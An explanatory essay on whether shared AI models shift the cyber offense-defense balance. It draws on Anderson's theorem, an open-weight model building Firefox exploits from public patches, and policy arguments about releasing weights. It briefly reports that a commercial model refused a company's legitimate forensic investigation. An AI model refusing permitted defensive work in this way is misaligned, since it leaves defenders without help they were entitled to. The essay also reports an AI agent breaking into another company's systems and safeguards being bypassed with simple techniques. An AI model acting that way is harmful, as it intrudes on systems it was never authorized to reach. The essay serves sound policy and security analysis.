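# Whether equal access to the same AI models leaves the balance between attack and defense unchanged

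## What the offense-defense balance is and what counts as equal access

The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, for a given kind of attack and given levels of effort on both sides. Scholars of war developed the idea to explain why some states feel threatened by their neighbors and others do not, and computer security researchers later adopted it. An AI model that can find flaws in software will find them for a criminal as well as for the company that wrote it. Some researchers conclude that the gains cancel out when both sides can run the same model. Others think the same model helps attackers more, and still others think attackers gain first and defenders later.

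### One model and one browser

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run it without the developer's supervision. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack the web browser Firefox as a hacker with little skill or money might.

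Their method relied on the way open-source projects publish repairs. When Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repairs a vulnerability (a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security), it publishes the repair, called a patch, in its public code some time before the new version reaches users. A patch protects a computer only once it is installed there. GLM-5.3 read the published patches, worked out what flaws they removed, and built an exploit (a program that turns a vulnerability into actual access). The exploit was a web page that stole a file from anyone who opened it in Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. The attack worked on all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It cost about $1,000 in computing per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

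Reading the patches was not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox, because the browser's other protections still blocked the attack. For those versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw. This was a zero-day, a flaw that attackers know about or use before the software's maker has a fix. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release.

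If Mozilla's engineers ran GLM-5.3 on the same code, they might find the second flaw before anyone builds a web page that exploits it. Z.ai encourages this use. It launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, together with the model, according to a ChinaTechNews article, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own tests found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including browser engines. That figure doesn't measure how many of the vulnerabilities have been repaired.

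So the same weights can help an attacker break into Firefox and help Mozilla fix its flaws. Ament and colleagues don't say which effect is larger. Their experiment could hardly show this, because they played only the attacker and similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing.

### How to measure the balance

Most definitions compare what the two sides must spend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, describes the balance as the comparative investment each side needs to win. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the standard illustration in 1995. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1.

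Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, pointed out that using a single ratio tacitly assumes that if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defense, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. That need not be true. In their example, a defender builds a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because the attacker can walk around it, so a defender who doubles the spending and finishes the wall gets far more than twice the protection. The balance then moves toward defense even if the attacker also doubles its spending.

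To allow for this, Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function that relates the attacker's expected success to how much the attacker and the defender each invest. Success can be a probability or a matter of degree, such as how much of a country's infrastructure an attack disrupts. They then derive two measures from this function.

- *Ratio-for-success* fixes the result and looks for the price. Take a company that spends $2 million on security, and suppose that an attacker needs at least $1 million for an even chance of breaking in. The measure divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, which gives 2. A higher number means an easier attack (Lynn-Jones's ratio is the other way up).
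- *Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the spending and looks for the result. If both sides spend the same amount, how likely is the attacker to get in?

Both measures depend on how much the defender is already spending. Suppose an attacker who matches the defender's budget succeeds 50% of the time when each side spends $1 million, but 30% of the time when each spends $10 million. The balance has shifted even though the budgets are still equal. This matters for AI because a shared model acts much like a larger budget for both sides, so it can shift the balance even if both gain equally. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for software flaws, growth in effort favors attackers when effort is low and defenders when it is high.

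Spending measures leave out timing. Robert Jervis, the political scientist whose 1978 article shaped the field, described the ease of attack in terms of both how much each side gets for its investment and how much an actor gains by moving first. Later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, have mostly treated the second as a separate subject. But timing mattered in the Firefox experiment, where an exploit for a flaw that Mozilla had already repaired was useful only because users did not have the repair yet.

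### Three meanings of "unchanged"

The claim that equal access leaves the balance unchanged can mean that the cost of an attack relative to the cost of defending against it stays the same, that the number of successful attacks does, or that the total harm does. Writers easily switch between these meanings because "balance" has never had one settled definition. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) found the word used for monetary expense, the extent of damage, the power to coerce a rival, and inconvenience, and doubted that a single definition was feasible or even desirable.

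An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Fifty large firms and a thousand small ones all run a program with the same kind of flaw. At first, a thief must spend $10,000 to break into a firm, and a firm must spend $10,000 to find and fix its own flaw. A break-in costs a large firm $1 million and a small firm $20,000. Thieves leave the small firms alone because breaking into one brings in only $5,000. Twenty of the large firms have paid to fix the flaw, and thieves break into the other thirty.

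Then a new AI model, available to everyone, cuts both costs to $1,000. Forty-five of the large firms and 600 of the small ones now fix the flaw. The other 400 small firms have nobody to do the work, and robbing them has become profitable.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a break-in : cost of preventing it | $10,000 : $10,000 | $1,000 : $1,000 |
| Break-ins at large firms | 30 | 5 |
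| Break-ins at small firms | 0 | 400 |
| All break-ins | 30 | 405 |
| Total loss to the firms | $30 million | $13 million |

The cost ratio stays at 1:1 throughout, yet successful attacks rise more than thirteenfold and total harm falls by more than half. Harm would not fall in every case: if each break-in cost a small firm $100,000, total losses would rise to $45 million at the same ratio. The outcome depends on which targets become worth attacking at the lower price and how many of their owners adopt the cheaper defense.

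Each of the three quantities is also hard to observe. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by as much as six orders of magnitude, so any measured cost ratio is very uncertain. The easiest figure to find is the number of disclosed vulnerabilities, which is not one of the three. That number rose so steeply in the autumn of 2026 that some people spoke of a "Black October." A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that hacking skills in open-weight models were doing little visible damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by that argument, though he admitted to being nervous. He reasoned that an exploit is one step of several, since whoever holds the Firefox exploit must still set up a website and get people to visit it. His point about the gap between flaws and harm is fair, but he doesn't estimate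 the size of the gap, and he says he is not a security expert.

### Equal access and equal ability

Equal access means that attackers and defenders can run the same AI model. The term does not cover the other things either side needs to benefit from the model.

Computing power is the most obvious of these. The attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each once everything was in place, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in all, including on a realistic test environment and preliminary trials. Money can also buy a better model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at security tasks, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. (People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.) A bank and a criminal who can both download GLM-5.3 are therefore on equal terms only if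 neither has access to a stronger model.

Attackers and defenders may also have different information to give the model. Firefox's source code, the text its programmers write, is public, so both sides can give a model the same material. Most commercial software reaches customers only in compiled form, which is much harder to read, so its maker can give the model material that outsiders don't have. This advantage is shrinking because, as Ament and colleagues note, AI is getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code. Defenders can also watch their own networks from the inside, which Lohn counts among the standing advantages of defense.

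Skill, in a broad sense, also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities should first specify the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Two groups with identical weights can differ in all six. Zhang drew up the list for attackers, but it applies equally well to defenders. A large software company and a hospital with two technicians may download the same weights and get very different protection from them.

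The last difference is authority to act, which has no close counterpart in skill or money. Only Mozilla can put a patch into the official version of Firefox, and the patch must then reach each user's machine. An attacker needs no one's approval. Lohn lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among the burdens of defense, but also notes that most attackers act illegally and must work around that. Attackers can also adopt AI tools without formal quality assurance. Defenders in critical sectors find the tools hard to adopt because there are no standard methods for assuring their quality, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

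A developer's safeguards can also make access unequal, sometimes to the defender's disadvantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate the intrusion with one of Anthropic's Claude models, but the model refused because of its security safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

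These differences affect how to interpret experiments. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines at the same time and under identical conditions. This design isolates how hard each role is in itself. It deliberately leaves out the slow approvals and uneven budgets of real organizations, so a draw would not show that a hospital and a criminal gang are evenly matched. Anyone making an argument about equal access has to specify whether they mean the task alone or also the people who carry it out.

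### Why the question bears on the release of weights

A company that keeps its model closed can monitor how customers use it, change its filters and cut off abusers. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still get a copy from someone who has stored one. Built-in refusals offer limited protection because users can retrain the model to remove them. With GLM-5.3, they may not need to. Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their attack to the model as a security exercise. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, but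 the Epoch AI group's experience supports their finding.

Publishing a model's weights also gives both sides access at the same time, whereas the developer of a closed model can choose who gets it first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to trusted partners at first, but for a much shorter time, and the weights were public within weeks.

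If the gains to attackers and defenders from a shared model cancel out, a head start of this kind is of little use, and a developer can publish weights for the sake of research and wider access without making software less secure. Many supporters of open models would like to reach this conclusion, and the computer scientist Ross Anderson's theorem about open and closed software offers a mathematical basis for it. If the gains do not cancel out, the mistake is hard to repair, because a developer who publishes weights too early cannot get them back. A developer who holds them back too long can still publish them later, although defenders will have gone without them in the meantime.

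## The case that equal access cancels out

Supporters of open-source software had long argued that publishing a program's source code makes it safer because more readers find more flaws. Opponents replied that some of those readers would be criminals. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that, under standard assumptions, publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof covers anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find by the same factor for everyone, so it also applies to a shared AI model if the model has that effect.

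### How speed drops out of the formula

Anderson started from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to estimate how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing. Flaws cause failures at different rates, and a common one may turn up once in ten minutes of random testing while a rare one turns up once in 10,000 hours. Testers usually find and remove the common flaws first, so the program fails less and less often.

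If a flaw has a failure rate of ε per hour, the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt). The failure rate of the whole program is then the sum, over all its flaws, of ε × e^(−εt). This sum depends on how many flaws there are of each rarity. Anderson and two colleagues had earlier found that the density of flaws with rate ε is about K/ε, where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the code. A large program therefore has about as many flaws that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as flaws that take 1,000 to 10,000. When ε × e^(−εt) is multiplied by this density, the two ε's cancel, leaving K times the total of e^(−εt) over all values of ε. That total is 1/t, so the failure rate after t hours of testing is about K/t.

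An attacker is one more tester, so K/t is also the rate at which an attacker finds a way in. If K is 1, an attacker needs an average of 10,000 hours to find a way into a program that has been tested for 10,000 hours.

Suppose that something makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If it hinders only the attacker, the rate at which the attacker finds flaws falls from K/t to K/(λt), which is the benefit companies hope for when they keep their source code secret. But if the defender has worked under the same handicap from the start, its t hours of testing are equivalent to only t/λ ordinary hours. Someone searching at ordinary speed would then find flaws at a rate of K divided by t/λ, which is λK/t. The attacker searches λ times more slowly than that, so the λs cancel and the attacker's rate is still K/t.

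Anderson gave a numerical version of this argument. If flaws become five times harder to find, a flaw that took ten minutes to find takes almost an hour. Yet 10,000 hours of testing still produce a program that runs for about 10,000 hours between failures, because although testers remove fewer flaws, the remaining ones are harder to trigger.

An AI model that speeds up the search is the same case with λ below 1. Defenders who search ten times faster remove more flaws in the same number of hours. Attackers also search ten times faster, but the remaining flaws are rarer, so finding one takes as long as before. The defender's testing hours divided by the attacker's average search time equal K at any speed. This ratio is close to the measure that Garfinkel and Dafoe call ratio-for-success, with hours in place of dollars. Anderson's theorem therefore supports the claim that the attacker's effort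 relative to the defender's stays the same. It doesn't imply that the number of successful attacks or the total harm stays the same, because more people may attack once an hour of searching becomes cheap.

### What has to be true

The proof requires a program with many flaws, so that averages are meaningful. The flaws must be independent, so that finding one doesn't help in finding the next. Testers and attackers must find flaws at random, and defenders must fix each one as soon as they find it.

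Anderson had some evidence that real software comes close to this. In a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he cited security researcher Eric Rescorla's study of public vulnerability databases. Rescorla found that the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks very slowly, as K/t predicts for a program that people have tested for a long time. The fit is loose, however, and Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case testing would bring no improvement.

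Anderson also knew of systems that break the conditions. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so the first discovery led to the rest. The attack on Firefox breaks the conditions in other ways. Mozilla's published patches showed GLM-5.3 where to look, so its search was not random, and the repairs had not yet reached users. Anderson added that a very large number of very rare flaws favors the attacker even when the other conditions hold.

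He explained what he thought the theorem was good for by comparing it with the revenue equivalence theorem in economics, which proves that, in ideal conditions, a seller earns the same on average from any well-behaved auction. Bidders might submit sealed bids, call out rising prices, or even pay at every round whether they win or not, but they adjust their bids to the rules, so the seller's average revenue stays the same. Yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to mobile phone companies, small differences in the rules had enormous effects. Britain and Denmark raised huge sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Bidders feared losing, signaled to each other and scared off newcomers, and the revenue equivalence theorem assumes that none of this happens.

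Economists still use the theorem as a list of conditions that an auction designer has to check. Anderson wanted people to use his own result in the same way, and he wrote that he had not proved open and closed systems equivalent in the real world. Used this way, the result requires anyone who thinks that a shared model favors attackers or defenders to name the condition that fails and show that it fails by enough to matter.

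### A tool that arrives midway

Anderson's proof compares a world where everyone has always had a tool with one where nobody has ever had it. AI models, however, arrived after decades of testing without them. Anderson did not work out this case, and the calculation that follows extends his formula and is not a published result.

Suppose defenders have tested a program for T hours when a tool appears that makes both sides m times faster. After another s hours, the defenders have done the equivalent of T + ms ordinary hours of testing. An attacker working at ordinary speed would then find flaws at a rate of K/(T + ms). But the attacker is also m times faster, so the actual rate is mK/(T + ms). Without the tool, it would have been K/(T + s).

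The table gives the attacker's average search time (one divided by the rate) for T = 10,000, m = 10 and K = 1.

| Testing hours since the tool arrived | Search time without the tool | Search time with the tool | How many times faster the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 10 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 5.5 |
| 9,000 | 19,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 1.9 |
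| 90,000 | 100,000 hours | 91,000 hours | 1.1 |

On the first day, the attacker's job becomes ten times easier, because the attacker has the fast new tool and the program was tested with slower methods. The defenders need 9,000 more hours of testing to restore the original level of difficulty. Even then, the attacker succeeds 1.9 times as fast as in a world without the tool, since 9,000 hours of ordinary testing would also have improved the program. The tool permanently cuts the attacker's search time by 9,000 hours, though this loss becomes proportionally smaller as testing continues. Cancellation is therefore a long-run result, which agrees with Anderson's remark that K/t "holds only at equilibrium."

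Defenders with larger budgets reach the long run sooner, because it is measured in hours of testing and they can run more copies of a model at once. A company that runs 100 copies gets through 9,000 hours in less than four days, while a volunteer who runs a single copy around the clock needs just over a year. In both cases, someone also has to fix the flaws the model finds. Anderson noticed this extra work when he considered giving source code to outside testers. Early releases would be less reliable, and although reliability would soon recover, the vendor's staff would have to fix many more flaws along the way.

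The formula also gives the value of a head start. If defenders have the tool to themselves for 9,000 hours of testing, the attackers' search time never drops below its old level. This is the reasoning behind schemes such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of its model. But Anderson pointed out that later work can outweigh an early lead. Suppose 30 employees each test a program for 1,000 hours, and having the source code makes each hour worth 100 of an outsider's. Their work equals 3 million outsider hours, which 30,000 outside testers would then match after 100 hours each. A head start therefore matters most for software that few people will later test.

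The calculation so far assumes that the tool arrives only once, but AI models keep improving. If the search became twice as fast after every 5,000 hours of testing, the attacker's average search time would level off at about 7,200 hours, however long the defenders kept testing. They could raise it further only by doing more testing between improvements.

### The advocates of open weights

People who argue for publishing weights seldom cite Anderson. They usually say that defenders outnumber attackers or are better equipped, so a shared model does no harm and probably helps.

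Meta was for years the best-known company to make this case. In a July 2024 blog post, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that wide deployment is better because "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors," a line quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in a *TIME* interview excerpted in Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*. Asked what would happen if a power-hungry person built a desire for power into an AI, he answered, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said the good systems would be smarter and would take down the bad ones the way police and armies do.

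Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open models. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and the police still keep a legal monopoly. His reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since a society can have a working police force without keeping every weapon scarce. But the police prevail because there are many of them and the law is on their side, and downloading a model provides neither numbers nor legal authority. Zuckerberg expected the good actors to be larger, and LeCun expected the good AIs to be smarter. Both men thus expected defenders to win by having more than the attackers, which is different from expecting equal gains to cancel out.

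LeCun also doubted that criminals could make much use of an open model. He told *Wired* in December 2023, in remarks that Business Insider reported, that they would need 2,000 specialized chips in a place where nobody could detect them, plenty of money and enough talent. The attacks on Firefox have since undercut that claim, because they needed nothing on that scale.

By the summer of 2026, the argument had gained much wider support. On July 24, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," but argue that a ban is the wrong response. They say that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks, and that open models let many teams look for flaws at once. They add that closed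 models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 235. They include NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run the models, and Meta and Mistral, which publish weights, but also the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Mozilla, maker of the browser that GLM-5.3 would break into that autumn. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models but joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while Anthropic stayed out. Another signatory, the Linux Foundation, argues in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* that people who depend on a model must be able to understand and secure it.

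Two weeks later Zuckerberg returned to the subject in *The Future is for Everyone*, which names "balance of power as the foundation of safety." PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* describes the thought experiment he uses to illustrate this, in which one person with the only superintelligent hacker could break into every system, but if everyone had one, every system would become harder to break into. He supports the second claim with the record of open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can find its flaws and install the latest versions.

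PPC Land points out that the thought experiment omits the case where access is broad but unequal. Meta itself plans to auction extra computing power. The thought experiment also omits a case that matters more here, early access for a chosen group of defenders, which is the real alternative to open release. Zuckerberg instead compares a tool that everyone holds with a tool that one person holds, which hardly anyone proposes. Showing that universal access is better than access for a lone hacker doesn't show that it is better than early access for defenders.

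The argument also has support from outside the AI industry. Chan and Ortutay's (2026) *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* reports that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed that shared access to open models helps protect voting and benefits systems from hackers who use AI. Zuckerberg himself does not apply the argument to every risk. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* notes that he trusts broad access to handle cybersecurity but wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks.

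A few writers go further and expect a shared model to favor the defense. Rohlf (2024), in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, starts from the common complaint that networks are cheap to attack and expensive to defend. He concludes that automating security work helps defenders more because their costs are higher. Ransomware gangs and other criminals looking for easy money depend on low costs, and he thinks even partial adoption of AI defenses could raise those costs enough to drive some of them out.

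The conclusion doesn't follow from high costs alone. If defending a network costs $100,000 and attacking it costs $10,000, a model that cuts both bills by 90% leaves the ratio at 10:1. Defenders gain an advantage only if the model takes over a larger share of their work than of the attackers'. Rohlf gives no figures for either share. He also concedes that defenses are useless where nobody adopts them, and that AI models may create more openings for attack than they close.

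### Defenders who would go without

Supporters of open weights have a stronger argument when they describe how restrictions hinder defenders. Their favorite example is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when commercial models refused to help the company investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company was analyzing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agent, so its requests contained large numbers of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed within the company.

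Hugging Face calls the refusals an asymmetry, since no usage policy restrained the attacker. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and presents the episode as a rebuttal to companies that call open models dangerous and their own closed ones safe. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but its advice is sound. Because the episode concerns an investigation after a break-in, it gives no indication of whether GLM-5.2 could have found the weak points in Hugging Face's systems before the intruder did.

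Foreign defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to their requests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe one such case in *Sovereign by necessity?*. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost them without warning. Fable returned for international customers on July 1 with tighter safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved institutions.

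Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country can end up like an underfunded hospital. Its enemies attack with the best models, but its defenders cannot get them because of price, a lack of computers or another government's decision. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance, because a government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US government decides.

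Open-weight models would only partly make up for losing access to closed ones, though. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking tasks. They gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of them, while the best closed models did in about 20. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap, but a defender who can use only open weights is still behind. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and that Beijing could restrict future ones.

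In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, the management scholar Aybars Tuncdogan writes that a government using a foreign company's model to check its own systems also has to hand over secrets, including source code and the plans of critical infrastructure. The provider's staff, backups and future owners then all become questions of national security. Tuncdogan suggests that Britain use the best commercial models for ordinary work and locally run ones for the most sensitive, rather than rely on open models alone.

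These cases show that restricting access harms some defenders. Open release could still change the balance, because it would also equip attackers who had lacked access. A policymaker has to compare the two groups, but nobody in this debate has counted either one.

### Whether earlier technologies moved the balance

The remaining argument is historical. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, notes that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware remain a nuisance that takes a small part of the internet's economic output, though a person in 1970 might have expected disaster on learning that any criminal would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever built. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any visible rise in biological attacks.

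Tabarrok's most striking evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The rate fluctuates from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to missiles. He infers that new weapons rarely shift the balance for long. He tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also exposes its users. He concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects AI to be different.

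Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, thinks the graph measures the wrong thing. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, he notes that the balance describes a pair of opponents, and usually a particular piece of territory, rather than the whole world. It also has no simple relationship to the number of deaths. Theory predicts more wars when attack is easy and longer wars when defense is easy, and the First World War killed millions while the front lines barely moved. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if the balance shifted a lot in either direction.

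O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when conquest is easy, and over the very long run a few powers have come to control far more territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe's main concern is a conflict between humans and a hostile AI, but another of his objections applies to any attack that does lasting damage. A brief advantage may be enough, because a later return to the normal balance doesn't help a people that a stronger neighbor has already wiped out.

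In response to Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart listed inventions that most historians credit with shifting the balance, including the cannon, which made castles useless, and the machine gun, which made trenches hard to storm. Another reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world has nothing to defend. Similarly, a ransomware gang has far less to protect than the hospitals it robs, and the hospitals do not attack anyone, so the idea that everyone both attacks and defends fits rival states much better than crime.

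Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy, and he attributes this to the growing share of business that takes place online. But stable harm despite rising spending could also mean that defense had become more expensive relative to attack and that defenders paid the difference. The historical record is good evidence against predictions of sudden collapse, but weak evidence that the costs of attack and defense move together, which is what Anderson's theorem is about.

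A closer precedent, from security itself, is the spread of easy-to-use hacking programs in the 2000s. Metasploit offers a library of ready-made exploits, sqlmap automates attacks on the databases behind websites, and Burp Suite intercepts and alters the traffic between a browser and a site. Many people feared that anyone who could download these programs would become a hacker. In his commentary for RUSI, Tuncdogan recalls that attackers did adopt them, but serious defenders also began using them to test their own systems. The programs became standard on both sides, and skill again decided the contest, at a higher level. He expects the same to happen with AI models that find flaws, with the advantage going to whoever is better at the work that models cannot yet do, such as recruiting an insider or interfering with physical machinery.

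This is probably the best historical case for cancellation, because everyone had access to the same tools. But Tuncdogan offers no figures on break-ins before and after the tools appeared, and he warns that some organizations may suffer before they adapt to the new ones. He also focuses on defenders who take security seriously. A small firm that never tested its own website got no benefit from sqlmap but faced more attackers who knew how to use it. And Metasploit mostly packages exploits for flaws that are already public, so a defender who installs patches promptly is safe from nearly all of them. Prompt patching would not have stopped the attack on the newest versions of Firefox, because that attack also relied on an unpublished flaw.

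## The case that equal access helps attackers more

Anderson's theorem treats attack and defense as the same activity, a search for flaws by two groups with opposite aims. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that they are different kinds of work and that AI can take over much more of the attacker's. His *One does not simply defend agentically*, which the NCSC published in September 2026, starts from the software security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that every problem in attack is technical, while every problem in defense is political.

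### Clear signals and live systems

An attacker can easily recognize whether an exploit works. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's examples: the exploit succeeds, or the malicious software "calls home" to its operator. A program that can detect whether an attempt succeeded can keep trying without supervision. In the attack on Firefox, the signal of success was whether the web page stole the file.

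Defenders often get no comparable feedback. After a quiet month, a company can't easily tell whether its new firewall rule stopped an intruder, whether nobody tried, or whether someone is already inside. Defensive mistakes also affect systems in use. A failed exploit may only waste some of the attacker's time, but a bad patch can cut off the connection that staff use to work from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop the company from taking orders. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that to some board members, a botched defense that took down their systems would look much like an attack, except that they can't confront an attacker.

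The political problems in Flake's maxim are mostly about money and permission. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a consultant's summary of the post, lists getting a budget to replace old equipment, finding a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. A better model doesn't provide the budget, the time, or the approval. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a similar limit in a British government trial of AI models in cyber defense, where the flaws that the models found still had to go through the usual review and patching.

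Chismon's contrast is slightly oversimplified. A company that searches its own code for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker, at least until it has to repair them. And an intruder inside a network can't easily tell whether anyone has noticed.

Chismon's prediction that attacks would grow also had little support when he made it. Martin notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. But by late November, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September, and it published advice on such attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The rise fits Chismon's prediction, but a count of attacks doesn't show how many more there would have been if defenders hadn't used AI too.

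Clear signals also help the companies that train models. A computer can often score attempts to find and exploit flaws, as Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of these attempts. If they can't score the rest of a defender's work in a similar way, models may improve faster at attack.

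### The price of running the model everywhere

Withers accepts that AI has helped defenders more than attackers in the past. Most automated security tools needed little computing power, so a company could run them on everything it owned. The most capable AI models need far more, especially when they work on a problem for a long time. Withers worries that defenders will be unable to afford to run the best models across all their systems, while attackers can afford to use them against a few.

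Suppose a company has 500 systems, each with its own software, and $100,000 to spend on scanning them. At $1 per system, it can scan them all for $500. At $1,000 per system, which is about what it cost to use GLM-5.3 on each version of Firefox, it can scan only 100. An attacker with $5,000 can examine five systems at that price. If the attacker picks them at random, there is a more than 99.9% chance that the company hasn't scanned at least one of them.

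Both sides pay the same price per system in each case, and scanning every system always costs 100 times as much as scanning five. The higher price hurts the defender because the defender can't afford to finish scanning, which leaves the defense incomplete, like the half-built wall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example.

The argument is weaker for software that many people use. Mozilla can pay for one thorough scan of Firefox and protect everyone who installs the resulting patches. The argument is stronger for a company's in-house programs and the way it has connected its machines, because nobody else will pay to check those.

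Falling prices would only partly help defenders. Open-weight models soon make a given level of skill cheaper. But an attacker can pay to use the newest model on a few valuable targets. A company that has scanned everything with last year's model is then safe only if the newest one finds no more vulnerabilities.

### Organizations that lag behind

Withers and Chismon are mostly concerned with defenders who want to use AI but run into obstacles. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about what it calls "trailing-edge" organizations, which have not yet adopted protections much older than AI. They depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (which requires proof of identity besides a password),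 and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

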